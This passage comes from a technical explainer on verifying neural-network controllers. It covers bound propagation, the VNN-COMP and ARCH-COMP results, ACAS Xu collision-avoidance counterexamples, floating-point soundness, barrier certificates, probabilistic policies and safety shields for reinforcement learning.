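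This procedure is called branch and bound. The tool computes bounds for a region, discards the region if the bounds prove it safe, and otherwise splits it and repeats the calculation on each part. It can split on whether a ReLU is active, as here, or split the range of an input. Splitting input ranges works well for ACAS Xu because the networks have only five inputs, whereas an image has thousands.

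Better bounds reduce the number of splits. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the field's main competition in both 2025 and 2026, replaces fixed intervals with straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, let z = x₁ − x₂, so that l = −1 and u = 1. The upper line for the first ReLU is (z + 1)/2, and for the second it is (1 − z)/2. When the tool adds them, z cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1. The lines preserve the connection between the two ReLUs that the intervals lost, so the proof needs no split at all.

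The α in the tool's name is the slope of the lower line. Every value between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can adjust the slopes to tighten the bound, and a poor choice only makes verification slower. The β is a multiplier that brings the conditions from each split into the calculation, much as λ does with the cost limit in the Lagrangian method. The calculations run on graphics processors, which can handle many regions at once.

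SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property with line bounds of this kind, but never splits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold. Tools with splitting proved all 139, which gives an idea of how much splitting contributes.

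### Why some networks remain out of reach

Katz and colleagues showed that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete. The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose inputs a, b and c are each 0 for false or 1 for true, and a clause of the puzzle requires at least one to be true. The expression ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network can add up such terms for hundreds of clauses. To rule out fractional inputs, it can also add x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The total can reach 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly check every network of this kind could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which no known method can do.

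This result concerns the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks turned out to be much easier to verify. In the 2026 competition, three tools completed all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. MathWorks now includes the benchmark in MATLAB as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

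Larger networks are still difficult to verify. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN completed 160 of 200 checks in 2026. It completed 38 of 60 on a set whose proposer deliberately included difficult cases. These checks are also narrower than those for ACAS Xu, since each determines only whether tiny changes to one picture can alter the classifier's answer.

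Marzari and colleagues found that many tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu but differ more on policies trained by reinforcement learning, where tools based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew. A good result on ACAS Xu is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work well on a robot's policy.

### Mapping all the unsafe inputs

Some methods look for every input on which a policy fails, instead of a single counterexample. Suppose the example network must meet a stricter property, that y stays below 0.8. The unsafe inputs are then those for which x₁ and x₂ differ by at least 0.8. They form two triangles in opposite corners of the square of possible inputs that together cover 4 percent of it.

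An exact method finds all such regions by working through the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Real networks can have a huge number of these combinations, and the regions may be split into so many pieces that storing them exhausts the computer's memory. Marzari and colleagues note that exact enumeration is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle for which even finding one may be hard.

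Approximate methods map most of the unsafe region but leave some gaps. PREMAP uses bound propagation, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe use random sampling. The table shows what share of the unsafe region each method covered in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, and how long it took.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
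| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin (joining an aircraft formation) | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

The exact method needed 6,352 seconds on VCAS. PREMAP had an approximation error of 0 percent on all four tasks, and the sampling methods had errors of 0.02 to 0.5 percent. All three methods left out part of the unsafe region, about a tenth on VCAS and about a quarter on CartPole and LunarLander. Developers can use the maps for retraining and to decide where to intervene during operation, but they cannot assume that inputs outside a map are safe.

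### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, compares tools on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools completed that year's competition. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,567 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. NeuralSAT combines a logic solver with bounds on the network, so constraint solving and bound propagation are no longer sharply separate approaches.

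In 2026, α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344 points out of 2,400. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,279. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck in the main part of the competition.

Verification tools can contain bugs. The competition includes artificial networks for which the organisers know the right answer, some built from logic puzzles like the one described above. Others contain a counterexample that ordinary searches tend to miss, so a tool that reports a proof for one of them must be wrong. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a written proof along with its verdict. A separate, simpler program could then check the proof, so users would not have to trust the tool.

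Even a correct proof of all ten ACAS Xu properties covers only single decisions in the situations those properties describe. Researchers have since found simulated encounters in which aircraft following the networks' advice collide.

### Rounding errors and deployed networks

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on exact real numbers. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

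Rounding errors can affect the verification tool's results. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) later presented an efficient way to find inputs that showed two verification tools were unsound.

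Some tools deal with this by rounding their bounds outwards, so that the true value stays inside. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough. Such bounds contain the output the network would have under exact arithmetic, but the aircraft runs a floating-point program whose output may lie outside them. That output may also vary with the processor and the order of operations. To show this, they built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order of additions, and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verification tool they tested was vulnerable to them.

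These networks are designed to deceive, and an aircraft manufacturer that trains its own has no reason to build one, so the attack is mainly a risk with networks from outside suppliers. But smaller discrepancies also occur without an attacker. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine and satisfied it on another.

They therefore scored the results twice, checking counterexamples once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of answers they counted as incorrect from 7 to 58, excluding those from SobolBox, a sampling tool that does not claim to be sound. Not all of the additional cases were faulty proofs. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed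 one.

The organisers tightened the rules for 2026. A counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly, and the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. If it breaks the property only when the outputs are allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that this makes the scoring reproducible but does not settle whether borderline counterexamples are real on other machines.

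A developer can reduce the risk by proving a property with a margin. For ACAS Xu, this could mean proving that the best turn scores better than "clear of conflict" by at least some amount m. The proof then holds on the aircraft if rounding on the aircraft's processor can never change the difference between the two scores by m or more. The developer would still have to show that this limit holds for the actual hardware and software, and Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about deployed networks are significantly harder to compute than those about ideal ones.

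## Proving whole encounters in ACAS Xu

When an intruder is directly ahead, none of the 42 ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues checked can advise "clear of conflict". This property covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with the two aircraft flying towards each other at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*). At those speeds they meet in under a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet, whereas a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The aircraft can therefore nearly collide even when the network gives the right advice, because they needed to turn much earlier.

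ACAS Xu issues new advice every second, so the requirement that the aircraft never come too close is a closed-loop property. Proving it requires both the networks and a model of how the aircraft move.

### Working backwards from a near-collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove this property for all the speeds and directions that the networks are meant to handle. To make the task as easy as possible for ACAS Xu, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, that the sensors are perfect, and that the unmanned aircraft keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory instantly and exactly. They acknowledge that a real system must cope with manoeuvring intruders, delays and sensor noise, but they argue that it should at least be safe without them.

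Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, just outside the range in which the networks operate. The unmanned aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. Either both stay at the same altitude, or the time until they lose vertical separation counts down steadily to zero.

Proving a property of a network for every possible input normally requires a network verifier. Bak and Tran avoided needing one by rounding the state to a grid before it reaches the networks. Their first grid had a spacing of 500 feet for positions, 100 feet per second for speeds and 1.5 degrees for headings. All states in a grid cell produce the same inputs, so running a network once gives its advice for the whole cell. The aircraft in the model still move continuously, and only the networks receive rounded values.

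The search starts from the near-collisions and goes back in time:

1. The program divides all possible near-collisions into cells. With 4 cells for position, 11 and 12 for the two speeds, 240 for heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion, there are 1,267,200 cases.
2. For each case, it calculates where the aircraft were one second earlier. The equations of motion are linear while the turn rate is fixed, so this calculation is exact for the whole set of states.
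3. It runs the networks on every grid cell that the earlier set touches, and keeps only the cells where they would have given the advisory that leads to the near-collision.
4. It repeats the last two steps on what remains. If nothing remains, no encounter can end in that near-collision. If the set extends beyond 60,760 feet, the program has found a possible starting point for one.
5. It replays the encounter from that starting point with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft nearly collide again, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise, the program halves one of the grid spacings and tries again.

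Working backwards saves effort because the near-collisions fit inside a circle 1,000 feet across, while the possible starting positions surround it at a distance of 10 nautical miles.

Bak and Tran proved that this procedure eventually either verifies that the rounded system is safe or finds a counterexample for the original one. Verifying the rounded system does not show that the original networks are safe.

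### Near-collisions under ideal conditions

The attempted proof failed. The program usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the replay too. In one case, the unmanned aircraft was flying at 140 feet per second (about 95 miles per hour) and the intruder at 1,113 feet per second. ACAS Xu advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, though this would probably require retraining the networks.

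A second case is more worrying because the advice itself caused the near-collision. An intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the unmanned aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, was already clear of its path. If neither had turned, the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart, as calculated from the starting positions and speeds in the paper. ACAS Xu advised a weak right turn and kept the aircraft turning right, and 54 seconds later the intruder was 254 feet away.

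Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by simulating many encounters with and without the system and comparing the number of near-collisions. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some near-collisions, as long as it prevents more.

Another counterexample points to a design fault. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When an intruder directly behind the aircraft drifts slightly to one side, the angle can jump from one end of this range to the other, although the situation has hardly changed. In this counterexample, the intruder was flying at only 390 feet per second, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn when the angle jumped, shortly before the near-collision. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause.

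### A proof for fast aircraft only

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and halved the grid spacing for positions and speeds. This time the proof succeeded. It covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

The result covers only the rounded system, and only at speeds of roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour, which few unmanned aircraft reach. The analysis also measures the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,000 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between two measurements. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

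The system was unsafe just below this speed range, at 950 to 1,000 feet per second. The program found a near-collision in the rounded system, then refined the grid until it found one with the original networks. In that encounter, the unmanned aircraft was flying at 964.1 feet per second, and the two aircraft were due to lose vertical separation after 75 seconds. At that moment they were 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit. This violates the specification, but a tiny change in the positions could bring the encounter within it, unlike in the case where the intruder came within 254 feet.

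A manufacturer could make the proof more useful by keeping the rounding step in the deployed system. Bak and Tran suggest that such a system, which behaves like a large lookup table, could be attractive for certification, though it would usually perform slightly worse. The approach works for ACAS Xu because a few numbers describe an encounter. A quadrotor's state commonly has 12 numbers, and a grid with only 20 values for each would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ cells.

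These failures concern an early prototype and do not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

### How much random simulation would have found

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each kind of vertical motion, under the same ideal assumptions. The table compares the results with those of the backward search.

| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
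| Average number of near-collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in a simulated near-collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Highest own speed found by backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

With changing altitude, the average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch amounts to about seven in 150 million runs. A tester who ran a single batch would have had about a 93 percent chance of finding none. Most of the simulated failures at the same altitude involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second. No intruder in these failures flew slower than 927.6 feet per second, so the simulations missed the failure with an intruder at 390 feet per second.

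These rates do not describe real flights, because Bak and Tran chose speeds and directions uniformly at random. An earlier evaluation, also with 1.5 million encounters, used realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and the estimated probability of a near-collision was about 1 in 10,000. Engineers need a figure like this to estimate risk, but they could not tell from it whether the noise or the advice caused the failures. A guided search, which uses earlier simulations to choose the next ones, can find rare failures more efficiently than random sampling.

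### Forward reachability and its growing error

Most tools for closed-loop properties work in the other direction. They start with a set of initial states, compute an over-approximation of the network's outputs for that set, and use the equations of motion to calculate the set of states the system could reach one step later. They then repeat this from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

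Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied this method to ten ACAS Xu encounters, including a head-on approach and a tail chase, and proved all ten safe. Each encounter had fixed speeds and headings, and only the aircraft's starting position varied. The proofs with the tool NNV covered positions within 100 feet of a starting point, while those with nnenum covered an area 10,000 feet long and 400 feet wide. Both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, so the encounters used only five of the 45 networks. The proofs cover a tiny part of the operating region, so they don't contradict the failures that Bak and Tran found.

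When a set of states is large enough to allow several advisories, the tool has to split it and follow each part separately. In one tail chase, NNV split the sets until it ran out of memory, so the researchers had to restrict the starting positions to a line.

The over-approximation also tends to grow with each step. Suppose a robot's position x is between −1 and 1, and its policy moves it by −0.5x, halfway towards zero. The next position is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that calculates the range of the movement separately gets −0.5 to 0.5, and adding this to the range of x gives −1.5 to 1.5. The true range halves at every step while the calculated one grows by half, so after ten steps the robot is within 0.001 of zero, but the calculated range extends to about 58 on either side.

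Good tools avoid this mistake by tracking how the movement depends on x. They still have to approximate the curved or kinked parts of the network and the dynamics, and the errors compound because a larger set is harder to approximate. In an example from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), the error margin for the network grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47 in a single step. The margin for the dynamics grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46, so most of the error came from the network. The paper proposes training the policy so that only the dynamics have to be approximated.

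Another remedy is to calculate several steps at once, which *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) suggests as a research direction. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes concrete reachability, which computes a new set after every step, from symbolic reachability, which avoids replacing intermediate results with simple boxes. Symbolic reachability keeps more information, but the problem to solve grows with every step.

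Developers can also train a policy to be easier to verify. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) started with a policy trained by ordinary safe reinforcement learning. They trained it further to be provably safe for one step, then two, and so on, adding a penalty whenever the calculated set of reachable states included an unsafe one. If some starting states remained unproven, they trained additional policies for those, so the choice of policy depends on where the system starts.

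On a lane-following task, they proved their policy safe for 80 steps from every starting state, compared with at most 8 steps for policies from five other methods. The other policies stayed safe for 500 steps from at least 99.9 percent of sampled starting states, so their short proofs partly reflect the limits of the verification tool. The policy with the longer proof earned a lower average reward, 214 compared with 320 to 383 for the other methods. On the hardest task, a drone flying around obstacles in three dimensions, the proof covered only 15 steps, although the drone stayed safe for all 500 steps in ten million sampled runs.

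### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety for an unlimited time without calculating a long sequence of sets. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for the next state x′.

The system starts where B is zero or negative, and the third condition keeps B zero or negative at every step. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the system can never reach one.

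For example, take a robot in a corridor with a wall at 10 metres. It starts somewhere between 0 and 4 metres, and at each step its policy moves it half of the remaining distance to a target at 8 metres:

x′ = x + 0.5(8 − x) = 0.5x + 4

The function B(x) = x − 8 is a barrier certificate. It is negative for all starting positions and positive at the wall and beyond. If x is at most 8, the next position is at most 0.5 × 8 + 4 = 8, so the third condition also holds. The function B(x) = x − 5 meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because a robot at 4 metres moves to 6. It is therefore not a barrier certificate, even though the robot is safe.

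The conditions involve at most one step of motion, so the error cannot accumulate over a long run. The difficulty is finding a suitable function. For complex systems, researchers often use a second neural network as B, and then have to verify the conditions for the policy, the dynamics and this network together. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) addresses this by training the policy together with its certificate. Wu and colleagues prove safety for a limited number of steps because they consider methods based on the third condition extremely hard to use beyond the simplest dynamics. They accept that their guarantee is clearly weaker.

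A barrier certificate does not show that the robot ever reaches its target, but a Lyapunov function can. This function is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases as the system moves. In the corridor, V(x) = |x − 8| halves at every step, so the robot is within 10 centimetres of the target after at most seven steps. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) combines the two methods for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

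### Policies that choose at random

The ACAS Xu networks always give the same advice in the same state. Many reinforcement learning policies instead assign a probability to each action and sample from those probabilities, which can help when the agent cannot observe everything or must balance several goals. The natural specification for such a policy is a limit on the probability of failure within a given number of steps.

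Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate an upper bound on this probability. They group the infinitely many states into regions and find the lowest and highest probability of each action within each region. The result is an interval MDP, a model whose transition probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers. A program then works out the worst case with the formula

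pₖ(s) = max Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) pₖ₋₁(s′)

where pₖ(s) is the bound on the probability of failure within k steps from region s. The maximum is over all the choices and probabilities that the model allows. The bound is 1 for an unsafe region, and p₀ is 0 for all others.

Suppose a car's policy brakes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 throughout a region, and failing to brake causes a crash. The upper bound on the crash probability is 0.3 for one step and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 for two steps. If the policy brakes with probability 0.9 in the states the car visits, the true crash probability over two steps is 0.19. Splitting the region into smaller ones narrows the ranges and tightens the bound, but takes more time.

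Bacci and Parker tested the method on three small tasks with a limit of three hours each. For a policy that keeps a ball bouncing, they proved that the probability of failure within 20 steps was zero. With a wide range of starting states, octagonal regions gave a bound of zero, while rectangular ones gave 63 percent under otherwise identical settings. The best bound was 3.1 percent over seven steps for a car following another, and 5.7 percent over six steps for balancing a pendulum. A high bound doesn't show that a policy is dangerous, because the regions may be too coarse.

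Random failures can also come from the hardware. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker examined policies that always choose the same action in a given state, but whose motors have a 20 percent chance of executing it twice. They calculated separate bounds for different starting states, so developers can see where the policy is safe to start. Their proofs covered seven steps and took 30 to 50 minutes.

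### What tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, has a category for closed-loop systems controlled by neural networks. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, all with networks of at most 1,000 neurons. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as essentially unchanged from 2025, although one tool, JuliaReach, became much faster on several tasks. The table shows a selection of the results.

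| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Unknown |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

The two navigation policies have the same architecture, but the developers trained the second on whole sets of uncertain states instead of individual ones. This let CORA verify it about 180 times faster. The result supports the approach of Wu and colleagues, who also design the training with verification in mind.

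No tool solved the docking task, in which a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit for 40 seconds. In CORA's analysis, the simulated flights looked stable but the calculated set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The fastest starting states are also within 2 percent of the limit, which leaves little room for error. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting speeds in each direction.

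The competition also includes VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. In one encounter, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending at 22.5 feet per second. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft avoids a near-collision for ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. Both tools found a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

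### The need for a trustworthy model

All these guarantees are about a mathematical model, and critics can reasonably object that a proof is only as good as its model. Bacci and Parker assume they know how the environment responds to each action. Wu and colleagues assume the same and represent the response with another neural network. A proof about their drone is therefore about a network that approximates equations, which themselves approximate a real drone.

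A small modelling decision can reverse the result. In one ARCH-COMP task, a policy has to swing a pendulum into a safe range within half a second and keep it there. Three tools modelled the policy as updating its command 20 times a second and holding it in between, and proved that it succeeds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse policies that update continuously, and it found that the same policy fails.

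The objection is weaker against counterexamples found under ideal conditions. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight, so neither noise nor an erratic pilot caused the near-collisions. However, their proof for fast aircraft does not cover intruders that turn.

Developers can rely less on an exact model by allowing for a limited error in it. If the robot in the corridor might slip forward by up to 0.5 metres at each step, then x′ is at most 0.5x + 4.5. The certificate B(x) = x − 8 no longer works, because a robot at 8 metres could reach 8.5, but B(x) = x − 9 does. This proof holds for every pattern of slipping within the limit. If the floor is wetter than expected and the robot slips 1.5 metres at each step, it moves from 4 metres to 7.5, then 9.25, and hits the wall on the third step. The developers have to establish the limit by measuring how far the robot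 slips on the floors where it will work.

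## Shielded agents in a water tank and other small models

To prove that a whole encounter is safe, a verification tool has to analyse the policy's network together with a model of the environment, and current tools can do this only for small networks. A shield also needs the model, but it checks each action the policy proposes instead of analysing the network, so the policy can be any size and can keep learning while the shield runs.

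*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning and explained them using a hot water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know. The agent has to find the levels that need little energy by trial and error, and the shield has to stop it from emptying or flooding the tank while it learns.

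### Turning the tank into a game

The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In linear temporal logic, where □ means "always" and X means "at the next step", the specification includes

□(level > 0) ∧ □(level < 100)

□((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

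The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for two more seconds. A matching rule applies when the valve opens.

The model of the tank is coarse. It contains the water level in whole litres and the ranges of the two flows, but no probabilities or heater. It has to over-approximate the real tank's behaviour, which can make the shield more cautious than necessary.

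A program combines the specification and the model into a two-player safety game. The controller sets the valve, and the environment can choose any flows within the ranges. The controller wins if the specification holds forever. Most states pair one of 100 water levels with one of six valve conditions (open or closed, with two, one or no seconds left before the valve may switch). One more state represents failure and another represents behaviour that the model rules out, for a total of 602.

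### Finding the states where safety can be kept

Some states are already lost before the tank is empty. If it holds 2 litres and the valve must stay shut for two more seconds, the controller can only hope that nobody runs a bath. The program finds such states by repeated elimination. It begins with W₀, the set of all states that satisfy the specification, and then calculates

Wₙ₊₁ = { s in Wₙ : some allowed action keeps every possible next state in Wₙ }

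until the set stops shrinking. At the lower end of the tank, this works as follows:

1. Level 0 violates the specification, so it is not in W₀.
2. At level 1 with the valve locked shut for at least another second, the level could fall to 0. The program removes these states.
3. At level 2 with the valve locked shut for two more seconds, the tank could be at level 1 a second later with the valve still locked. The program removes this state too.
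4. At level 3 with the valve open and free to close, closing it could lead to the state from the previous step. But the controller can leave the valve open, and the level then cannot fall, because the inflow is at least as large as the outflow. This state stays, and nothing more drops out at the lower end.

The remaining set, W, is called the winning region. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions after which every possible next state is in W. It therefore blocks closing the valve at level 3 but allows it at level 4. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, or up to 6 litres, so the shield allows opening it at level 93 but not at level 94.

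Alshiekh and colleagues proved that every run under this construction satisfies the specification as long as the tank behaves as the model allows. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if the environment could then force a failure. It may still block actions that would have turned out well, because the tank might not lose any water at level 3.

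### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. The first kind requires a training algorithm that can handle a different list of allowed actions at every step. The second works with any training algorithm, as Pranger and Könighofer note, and also with a trained policy.

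Correction complicates learning, because the agent proposes one action and experiences the result of another. Alshiekh and colleagues tried penalizing the rejected action and, separately, crediting it with the reward its replacement earned. In some experiments the agent ranked three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one.

They tested the shields on four kinds of task:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs and the other a moving opponent. The shielded robots broke no rules and tended to learn faster. In the grid with the opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route.
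- A simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training. With one, it never crashed and it learned faster.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. It also stopped the submarine from surfacing without any rescued divers while it had enough oxygen. The shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same.
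- In the water tank, agents with and without a shield all found the best policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

Part of the speedup in the grid worlds came from extra learning updates. When the shield rejected a proposal, the agent updated its estimates for both the rejected actions and the one it carried out, for up to four updates in a single step. These tasks were also easy to model. The program computed each of the grid, car and tank shields in about two seconds or less, and the grid-world models were exact.

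### Risk that cannot be zero

A shield of this kind tolerates no risk. On a slippery floor beside a drop, every action may carry some chance of a fall, and the winning region may then be empty. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed comparing each action with the safest one available. Their δ-shield allows action a in state s if

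δ × risk(s, a) ≤ minₐ′ risk(s, a′)

where risk(s, a) is the probability of an eventual failure if the agent takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The agent always has at least one action left.

Jansen and colleagues tested this on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They learned the ghosts' habits from observation and calculated the risk over only the next ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 percent. With three ghosts, it rose from 1 to 7 percent. With four, the player won no games with or without the shield, although its average score rose from −129 to 340. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep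 several ghosts from encircling the player.

The δ-shield has a more basic weakness, which a small model from Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, makes clear. Picture it as a robot's route in three stretches. On each of the first two, the robot can take a safe detour or a shortcut with a 10 percent chance of a fall. The last stretch has no detour and also carries a 10 percent chance of a fall. The total risk is then

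- 10 percent with both detours,
- 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent with one shortcut,
- 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent with both shortcuts.

Suppose the specification allows a total risk of 20 percent, and δ is 0.5. At the first stretch, the shortcut has a risk of 0.19 and the detour 0.10. Since 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.10, the shield allows the shortcut. If the robot gets through, the risks are the same at the second stretch, so the shield allows the shortcut again. The total risk is 27.1 percent. On a route with 20 such shortcuts, it would be 89 percent.

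Each check assumes that the robot will behave as safely as possible from then on and ignores the risk already taken. The absolute limit that Pranger and Könighofer place on each action has the same problem. A limit of 20 percent would allow both shortcuts. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices can violate the specification with high probability. They considered assuming the worst future behaviour instead, but this could leave the agent with no allowed action.

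### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

An ideal shield would make every policy safe and never change the actions of a policy that is already safe. A shield with a risk limit of zero does both. Heck and colleagues proved that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can do both.

Their counterexample needs only five states. Chance sends the agent to one of two rooms, with a probability of one half each. Both rooms have a safe exit and a trapdoor that always leads to failure. The total risk may be at most 0.5. Consider three policies:

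| Policy | Left room | Right room | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trapdoor | Safe exit | 0.5 |
| B | Safe exit | Trapdoor | 0.5 |
| C | Trapdoor | Trapdoor | 1 |

Policies A and B meet the limit, so the ideal shield must leave them alone. It must change policy C.

Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the trapdoor. The shield cannot determine whether the policy is A or C, because it receives only the path so far and the proposed action. If it blocks the trapdoor, it interferes with A. If it allows the trapdoor, it has to block the one in the right room, since otherwise C would fail every time, and that block interferes with B. A better algorithm would not help, because the information that distinguishes A from C is about a room the agent never entered.

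The theorem applies to shields that work without knowledge of the policy. A developer who has the finished policy can calculate its behaviour in both rooms before deployment, as Bacci and Parker did when they bounded the probability of failure. This requires analysing the network, which the shield was meant to make unnecessary.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

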